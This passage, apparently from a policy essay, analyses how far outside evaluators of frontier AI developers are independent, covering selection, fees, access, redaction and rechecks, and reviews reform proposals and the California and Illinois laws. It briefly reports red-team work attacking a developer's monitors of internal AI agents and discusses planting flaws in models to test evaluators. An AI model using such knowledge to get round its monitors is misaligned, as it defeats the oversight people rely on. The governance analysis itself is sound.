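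Social ties are harder to assess. People who test frontier models and people who build them belong to a small field, so something like the cultural capture that Kwak described among financial regulators could happen without anyone intending it. The embedded arrangement may strengthen these ties, since the team now shares an office with the people it assesses. But personal ties alone don't show that METR has softened a finding, and they may also lead company employees to confide in it. Comparing METR's reports on Anthropic and OpenAI could help readers look for unequal leniency, but METR has different access at each company.

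Anthropic gave METR a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions for METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. METR tried to mark every conclusion that relied on evidence the public couldn't see. In November, METR published a report, separate from the embedded work, which estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR based the estimate on about 11 weeks of internal data and interviews with staff.

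That finding was awkward for a company whose chief executive had just called for a slowdown, but it may have pleased investors, so it is only a weak test of whether METR would publish something that hurt Anthropic. The redactions, which kept METR from giving more detailed estimates, are more informative. "We redacted a lot," wrote Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, who accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) also reports his explanation that the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster.

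Both reasons are plausible, but an outsider can't tell how far they explain each redaction. METR has said that its report on the embedded work will describe its scope, access and limitations, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Readers can use that description to judge how far to trust a conclusion, but they still have to take METR's word for the hidden evidence.

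### Selection, fee, renewal and access

Anthropic and OpenAI selected all of these evaluators themselves. OpenAI also approves each member of Transluce's embedded team, and can screen them for problems with security, confidentiality or conflicts of interest. Though these grounds are sensible, a company could use them to turn away a reviewer it expected to be strict. Hiring four organizations would make it harder to rely on a lenient one, but OpenAI gave them mostly different questions, so they will seldom check one another's findings the way the engineers in Gujarat checked the auditors'.

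These agreements protect evaluators from pressure over fees better than from other kinds of pressure, at least where the terms are known. METR and Transluce take no payment, so neither has a fee to lose. Accenture has other business with Anthropic. The Information reported that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire is evidently not desperate to please OpenAI, but it might still want OpenAI as a customer or a buyer later.

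Renewal matters more in the OpenAI agreements because they are short. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow their six-week pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027 but haven't settled the details. The pilot ends in mid-January, so Transluce may be writing its report on OpenAI while negotiating for better access. METR and OpenAI have also agreed to a further assessment, but only preliminarily. SecureBio faces the clearest incentive at Anthropic, which will consider giving it more access and more freedom to publish after seeing how its current review turns out. Even if Anthropic means to reward only good work, SecureBio can't be sure that Anthropic will consider a harsh review good work.

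An evaluator's access also depends on how much time it gets. SecureBio and OpenAI had agreed on five business days for testing OpenAI's Astra model before its public release, but SecureBio got four and had to reduce the scope of its assessment. According to the voluntary standard under which SecureBio disclosed this, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and can almost dictate terms. Transluce's right to publish refused requests reduces this imbalance a little, since OpenAI has to expect readers to ask why it refused. METR's wider access at Anthropic reduces it further, because the team can find many documents without asking for them.

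### The developer still decides

These evaluators can inform release decisions, but Anthropic and OpenAI still make the formal decisions, subject to the informal pressure that the US government applied in 2026. Anthropic can release a model even if METR publishes that it is dangerous. A four-month assessment like Apollo's may also end after OpenAI has released some of the models being assessed.

An evaluator could still have some real authority in Aghion and Tirole's sense. If METR reported a serious danger in a model that Anthropic was about to release, the company would find it hard to release the model without an explanation, and officials would have a reason to intervene that didn't come from the developer. How useful the report was to officials would depend on what had been redacted. Transluce's unredacted findings go to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so a Commerce Department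 official who relied on the published report would know less about the danger than the company that wanted to release the model.

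## Changing who selects, pays and publishes the evaluator

Anthropic and OpenAI chose their own evaluators and wrote most of the terms. Researchers and legislators have proposed taking some of those choices away from developers. In 2026, California and Illinois passed laws on outside evaluation.

Evaluators drafted several of the proposals. AEF-1, a voluntary standard from 2025, sets minimum conditions for an independent evaluation. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) does the same for evaluators who work inside a company. This open letter of 18 September has more than 100 signatories, including the heads of Transluce and of AVERI, an institute that promotes AI audits. Staff of METR, Apollo and Transluce contributed to *Frontier AI Auditing*. Evaluators would gain from the wider access and steadier funding they recommend. The evidence from Gujarat and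 the rating agencies gives better reasons for some of these measures than the evaluators' support does.

### Assigning the evaluator

In a November 2026 paper, Kalkar and colleagues propose the most detailed alternative to letting developers choose their evaluators. A designation body would decide which licensed private evaluators, called independent verification organizations (IVOs), are qualified, and for what kind of work. A separately governed fund administrator would then assign one to each evaluation. IVOs would apply by submitting a test plan, and a committee would check the plans for technical quality before comparing their costs. If several IVOs qualified, the committee would rotate among them or hold a competition. The developer could object to its evaluator only by documenting a conflict of interest or a missing qualification.

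That limit on objections helps keep a developer from raising its chance of getting a lenient evaluator. Suppose six evaluators are qualified and one is lenient. A developer that chooses freely gets the lenient one every time, while a random draw selects it one time in six. If the developer could first strike three of the others without giving a reason, the chance would rise to one in three.

Random assignment achieves less when few evaluators are qualified, which may be true for specialized dangers such as AI help with designing pathogens. Kalkar and colleagues note that the current pool is small and overlaps heavily with developers' staff. They cite a warning from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a nonprofit, that shared networks and ideas could produce a "monoculture". Random assignment would not correct an outlook shared by everyone in the pool.

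Accreditation could at least keep out incompetent evaluators. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends an accreditation program with several tiers and specialties. It also proposes a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of American public companies. The nonprofit could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would have the final say over the nonprofit's standards.

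Kalkar and colleagues suggest testing evaluators' skill during their routine work, without telling them which cases are tests. For AI, an accreditor could ask developers to submit models with planted flaws. If an evaluator had to find the flaw in at least six out of ten models, one that catches 80% of flaws would pass 97% of the time, and one that catches 40% would pass 17% of the time. If evaluators believed these were a valued client's real models, the test would also expose those who suppress findings. But ten test models would be hard to hide among the few evaluations an organization does in a year, so the accreditor would have to spread them over several years or plant flaws in individual safeguards.

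### Paying the evaluator

The open letter's signatories would forbid any payment that depends on an evaluator's findings. Kalkar and colleagues apply the same rule to an IVO, which would earn nothing extra for finding either fewer failures or more. The IVO would be paid at milestones, such as finishing data collection and delivering the final assessment, if certified staff had followed the approved plan.

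A ban like this doesn't remove an evaluator's fear of losing the next contract. Milestone payments also reward evaluators for completing the plan, so they have little financial reason to pursue anything odd they notice outside it.

With a pooled fund, an evaluator's income doesn't depend on any one developer. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that developers create one voluntarily, with the first money coming through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association. A voluntary fund wouldn't need legislation, but developers could stop contributing whenever they disliked the results.

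Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts, shows that a voluntary fund can make a reviewer only partly independent of the company that pays for it. Kalkar and colleagues explain that Meta initially put $130 million, meant to cover six years, into an irrevocable trust that also holds the board members' contracts. Meta therefore can't take the money back after a decision it dislikes, but the board will eventually need Meta to top up the trust.

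A compulsory levy would remove that threat too. Public companies must already pay fees to support the PCAOB or face legal action. Under Kalkar and colleagues' plan, AI developers would pay in advance, based on the expected workload. Suppose 20 releases a year need evaluations costing $1 million each, and rechecks and administration add $5 million. Five developers would then pay $5 million each on average. That is 1% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million a year, and a much smaller share for the leading developers.

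With a levy, developers would try to influence the fund, much as drug companies negotiate with the FDA over what their fees will buy. Kalkar and colleagues would keep both developers and IVOs out of the fund's governance and have a public body approve its budget. The fund's administrator wouldn't need to see an IVO's findings, which would make it harder to punish the IVO for a strict report.

Developers can also influence evaluators through other business. The letter's signatories would exclude evaluators that do other significant business with frontier AI companies. Accenture, whose evaluation partnership with Anthropic was announced on the day the letter appeared, would probably fail this condition because it promotes Anthropic's tools. Kalkar and colleagues would also forbid IVOs to sell advice or repairs to the companies they evaluate, as American law forbids financial auditors to sell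 their clients certain other services. *Frontier AI Auditing* would require auditors to disclose financial relationships, but it calls only for alternatives to payment by the audited company to be "urgently explored".

### Fixed terms and guaranteed access

A single non-renewable term removes the evaluator's fear of losing a renewal, but its knowledge of the developer is lost when the term ends. If a new team needs three months to learn the developer's internal systems, it spends a quarter of a one-year term learning them, or a twelfth of a three-year term.

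*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends continuous assessment because models and safeguards change so quickly. A developer could combine this with rotation by replacing a third of the assessment team each year. But an evaluation organization that leaves one developer will soon want work at another, and there are only a few developers. If developers still choose their evaluators, they can avoid one with a reputation for strictness. Gujarat limited how long an audit firm could serve the same plant, but its auditors still invented readings.

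Even a very small team can learn a lot if it has access. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. According to Charnock and colleagues, this was the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer, and it found several previously unknown vulnerabilities.

The voluntary documents differ in how much access evaluators should get. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* summarizes AEF-1 as requiring at least open-ended queries to the model, and ideally access to its internals. Under AEF-1, evaluators should also have enough time and computing power for exploratory tests, and control over the scope, methods and presentation of their evaluations. The open letter's signatories want embedded evaluators to have the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, including candid one-on-one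 conversations with staff. Charnock and colleagues would require the developer to give a specific reason whenever it refuses a request for information.

A developer can break any of these promises without breaking the law. Kalkar and colleagues therefore propose that legislators create a procedure for settling disputes. The IVO would list the evidence it needs in its test plan, and the designation body would judge whether the request was proportionate. If the developer objected, it would have to propose an alternative, and an arbitration authority could make a binding decision. The procedure borrows from the European Union's Digital Services Act, which gives researchers access to data from large online platforms.

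Arbitration would have to be fast, because a two-week dispute would take up nearly half of the 30 days of early access that the US government can get under Executive Order 14409. If evidence is still missing after arbitration, Kalkar and colleagues would let the IVO report that it had too little to reach a conclusion. Officials should not treat such a report as a pass, because developers would then gain by withholding evidence that might make them fail.

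Evaluators may also need to keep their tests secret from the developer. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot by AVERI in which, according to staff at Google DeepMind, "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". This makes it harder for a developer to prepare a model for particular questions, but it doesn't ensure that the developer will release the version the evaluator tested.

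### Controlling publication

Charnock and colleagues want embedded evaluators to publish detailed reports at least quarterly. The developer could redact narrowly defined sensitive information, but the evaluator would keep editorial control and state whether a redaction affected a conclusion. The open letter's signatories want a time limit on redaction and would allow it only to protect intellectual property, customer information, privacy, security or public safety.

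An exception for intellectual property could be large, and might cover the commercially sensitive details that Anthropic redacted from METR's November report. If developers could redact only for security, competitors could read their trade secrets, so developers would probably resist giving evaluators access. It would be easier to give the approving official the full report and the public a redacted one.

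Kalkar and colleagues propose giving the developer and the designation body the full record of an evaluation, and giving the public a statement of its scope, result and limitations. Under their proposal, a regulator or court would get the full record if the developer needed to take corrective action. But an official deciding on a release would also need the full record after a favorable report, because a pass may depend on a test that the evaluator couldn't finish.

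The order in which people learn of a problem also matters. Charnock and colleagues propose that serious concerns go first to a senior employee responsible for safety, then to the company's board or another oversight body, and, as the practice matures, to a government body if they remain unresolved. An official could therefore approve a model while the company was still discussing a concern internally. If a statute gives an official power over releases, the evaluator should be able to tell the official and the board at the same time.

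Even an unredacted report can mislead if it doesn't explain how the evaluator worked. *Audit Cards* (2025) examined existing evaluation reports and found that most left out auditors' backgrounds, conflicts of interest and level of access. It proposes a standard format that includes all three. *Frontier AI Auditing* also proposes that findings lapse automatically when their main assumptions no longer hold. A pass would then lapse if the developer weakened a safeguard, provided that someone was required to report the change.

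Developers have already accepted some loss of control over publication. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR thanks Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for allowing more access to non-public information and more editorial independence than in earlier outside evaluations. Because the companies did this voluntarily, they could allow less of both next time.

### Rechecks and liability

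Rechecks work much better if the developer no longer chooses the evaluator. In the earlier example, an evaluator that reported a flaw had a 50% chance of losing a client worth $10 million, so reporting the flaw cost it $5 million on average. Suppose that being caught hiding the flaw would cost it $20 million, which is everything it owns. It then has a financial reason to report the flaw only if the chance of being caught is above 25%. If a recheck finds a hidden flaw 80% of the time, someone would have to recheck more than 31% of evaluations.

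If an outside body assigned the evaluators, and this reduced the chance of losing the client to 10%, honesty would cost the evaluator $1 million on average, and rechecking just over 6% of evaluations would be enough. With 20 releases a year, the number of rechecks needed would fall from seven to two.

Kalkar and colleagues propose paying for rechecks from a protected reserve, and neither the developers nor the original evaluator could veto them. The designation body would also review a random selection of evaluations, along with those that had the most serious consequences or led to credible complaints. An IVO that drew an unsupported conclusion would repeat the analysis at its own expense, and it would get no new assignments after serious or repeated failures.

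Lawsuits could make exposure more expensive for an evaluator, but only up to the value of its assets and insurance. A federal discussion draft of June 2026, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would give licensed IVOs immunity except for willful misconduct. That would protect an honest evaluator from a developer's retaliatory lawsuit, a protection the open letter's signatories also want. Suppressing a finding would presumably count as willful, but a victim would struggle to prove it, and a careless IVO would pay nothing. *Frontier AI Auditing* would protect auditors only if they followed established best practices, so careless ones could still be held liable.

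An insurer that covers a developer's losses has its own reason to want an accurate evaluation. A commentary in Fortune (2026) argues that independent verification would provide the trusted evidence insurers need before they can cover the risks of frontier AI. An insurer could then insist on choosing the evaluator. But if its policy pays at most $1 billion, the insurer has no financial reason to care whether a catastrophe does $1 billion of damage or $100 billion.

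### Whether competition among private verifiers would work

Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic proposed in 2023 that governments set the outcomes they want and license private regulators to achieve them. The nonprofit Fathom has a similar plan for independent verification organizations (IVOs). As in Ball's system of private regulators, developers that opted in and were certified would get some protection from liability, and an IVO that failed to ensure the required outcomes could lose its license. Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, argues that this would separate technical facts from political choices. Competition is supposed to lead IVOs to develop better tests.

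Scholl replies in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that competition would instead reward speed and low cost. Developers would choose undemanding IVOs, just as banks took their securities to the more compliant rating agency.

Fathom's plan depends on the government identifying a bad IVO by its results. Suppose the government will tolerate a 0.1% risk of catastrophe per model, and a lax IVO certifies ten models a year, each with a 1% risk. The lax IVO would have a 74% chance of going three years without a catastrophe, compared with 97% for an IVO that met the standard. Three years without a catastrophe would therefore be weak evidence of which kind of IVO the government had licensed. The plan suits common harms better, such as bad medical advice from a chatbot, because complaints would arrive within months. For rare harms, the government could judge IVOs by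 rechecking their work and planting flaws for them to find, but it would then need much of the technical expertise it had hoped to leave to the market.

The government must also be willing to punish a bad IVO once it finds one. Scholl says the accountants of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, were fined $745,000. In the recheck example, honesty would cost the IVO $5 million, so a $745,000 fine would not make dishonesty unprofitable even if the IVO were certain to be caught. Clients abandoned Arthur Andersen, Enron's accountants, but Scholl says governments have since avoided destroying large accounting firms because so few remain. Governments would probably be at least as reluctant to close one of the few organizations that can test frontier models. Scholl adds that Hadfield and Clark would let a private regulator penalize a developer, whereas an IVO under Fathom's plan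 could only withdraw certification and lose the client's fees.

The record from Gujarat and from bond ratings supports Scholl's view of what happens when a company chooses its own evaluator. He also argues that AI buyers might not insist on strict IVOs, because much of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people. This is less true of ordinary failures, because a hospital that buys an AI system has good reason to care whether the system leaks patients' records.

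Scholl goes too far in claiming that random assignment would destroy the incentive to improve. The Gujarat experiment combined random assignment with higher pay for the most accurate auditors. An AI fund could similarly assign work by lottery and give each IVO tickets based on its accuracy in rechecks. An IVO with twice as many tickets would expect twice as much work, and no developer could choose an IVO for being lenient. Competition can therefore improve evaluations if someone other than the developer judges them and has a reliable way to measure accuracy.

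Scholl doubts that private testing would stay insulated from politics, and notes that evidence of vaccines' safety has not kept them out of political disputes. The White House reportedly stopped the US government's testing centre from publishing by issuing an instruction, which would be harder to do to a private organization. But a government that licenses IVOs could threaten to revoke the license of one whose findings it disliked. Legislators could reduce this danger by listing the grounds for revocation in the statute and letting IVOs appeal to a court.

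### What California and Illinois enacted

California has adopted a voluntary form of the IVO plan. CIO Dive reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill, SB 813, on 9 September 2026. California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of an earlier version, names Fathom as the bill's source. Under the law, the state's Government Operations Agency designates IVOs that demonstrate "expertise, independence, and documented methods". According to Kalkar and colleagues, the law doesn't require developers to obtain an evaluation from an IVO, so a developer can avoid strict IVOs by hiring a lenient one or none.

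AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for independence, transparency and integrity. Auditors must register by 2029. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) estimates that an earlier version, which also let the public report misconduct by auditors, would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. The upper figure equals the annual budget of the federal testing centre.

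Illinois has gone further by making audits compulsory. MINT Research reports that SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July, requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits from 1 January 2028 and publish summaries. The developer still chooses the auditor. The Act, as quoted by Charnock and colleagues, requires each developer to "annually retain a third party" to audit its compliance.

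The auditor has to be "competent" and "financially independent" of frontier companies, but Kalkar and colleagues list no authority in the Act that decides who qualifies. A company normally pays the auditor it retains, so financial independence presumably still allows the auditor to take money from the developer. It might rule out owning the developer's shares or accepting pay that depends on the result. Unless the requirement also limits how much of an auditor's income can come from one developer, the auditor will still fear losing the client.

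The Act also requires developers to publish their own frameworks for managing risk, and the audit covers compliance with the Act. An auditor might therefore find that a developer had complied even though its framework was weak. The annual schedule also limits the audits' value for release decisions. Kalkar and colleagues report that leading developers average about two months between releases, so a company could release about six models between annual audits.

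The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in Congress in July 2026, would require the largest developers to undergo an assessment every six months by an IVO licensed through the Commerce Department. Connecticut's pilot program, which can approve up to five IVOs, lets verified companies obtain "evidentiary support" in civil lawsuits. That gives developers a reason to volunteer, but it also makes a favorable report more valuable, so developers who can choose their IVO will have more reason to look for a lenient one.

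### Constitutional limits on private verifiers

Congress could go further than Illinois and ban any release that an IVO had not certified. This would raise a constitutional problem because the Supreme Court has limited the power Congress can give to private parties. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Court struck down a law that let a majority of coal producers and miners set working hours and wages for the rest. Four years later, in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins*, it upheld a system in which private boards proposed coal prices and a federal commission decided on them.

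The Court drew the same distinction in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). Telecommunications companies pay into a fund that subsidizes service for rural areas, schools and people on low incomes. A private nonprofit estimates the fund's needs, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) uses the estimates to set the charge each quarter. The Court upheld this arrangement 6–3 because the nonprofit only advises and the FCC makes the decision. Yet the proposed charge takes effect if the FCC does nothing for 14 days. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the constitutional test seems to depend mainly on who has formal authority, even if the private body has much of the real authority.

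An IVO that supplies evidence to an official should pass this test easily. Kalkar and colleagues describe findings as "evidence, not verdicts" and leave regulators and courts to decide what follows from them. A certificate that no official could override would be much more vulnerable to challenge.

Recent litigation over horse racing shows how Congress might reduce the risk. Congress had let a private authority write and enforce safety rules for the sport. In 2022 a federal appeals court struck this down because the Federal Trade Commission couldn't change the rules, and Congress then gave the commission the power to change them. Appeals courts still disagreed about whether the authority could enforce the rules, and in June 2025 the Supreme Court told them to reconsider in light of *Consumers' Research*. An AI statute would therefore be legally safer if an official could change an IVO's standards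 and review its findings.

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes an "auditor of auditors" modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. This body would meet part of the requirement, since the government would approve its standards, but Congress would still have to decide who could remove its members. In 2010 the Supreme Court struck down the accounting board's removal rules because they put two layers of protection between its members and the president.

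These limits on Congress don't apply to state legislatures in the same way, but states must still respect due process. In 1928 the Court struck down a Seattle ordinance that let neighbors block a home for elderly poor people, partly because the neighbors could withhold consent for selfish or arbitrary reasons. A developer could make a similar objection to an IVO with ties to a competitor.

The constitutional limits also affect the earlier suggestion to bar officials from approving a flagged model until the developer fixes the flaw or a second evaluator finds the flag was mistaken. If both evaluators are private, they could together block a release without any government decision. Congress could avoid this by having the government's testing centre give the second opinion, or by letting the developer appeal to a senior official who didn't handle the original application.
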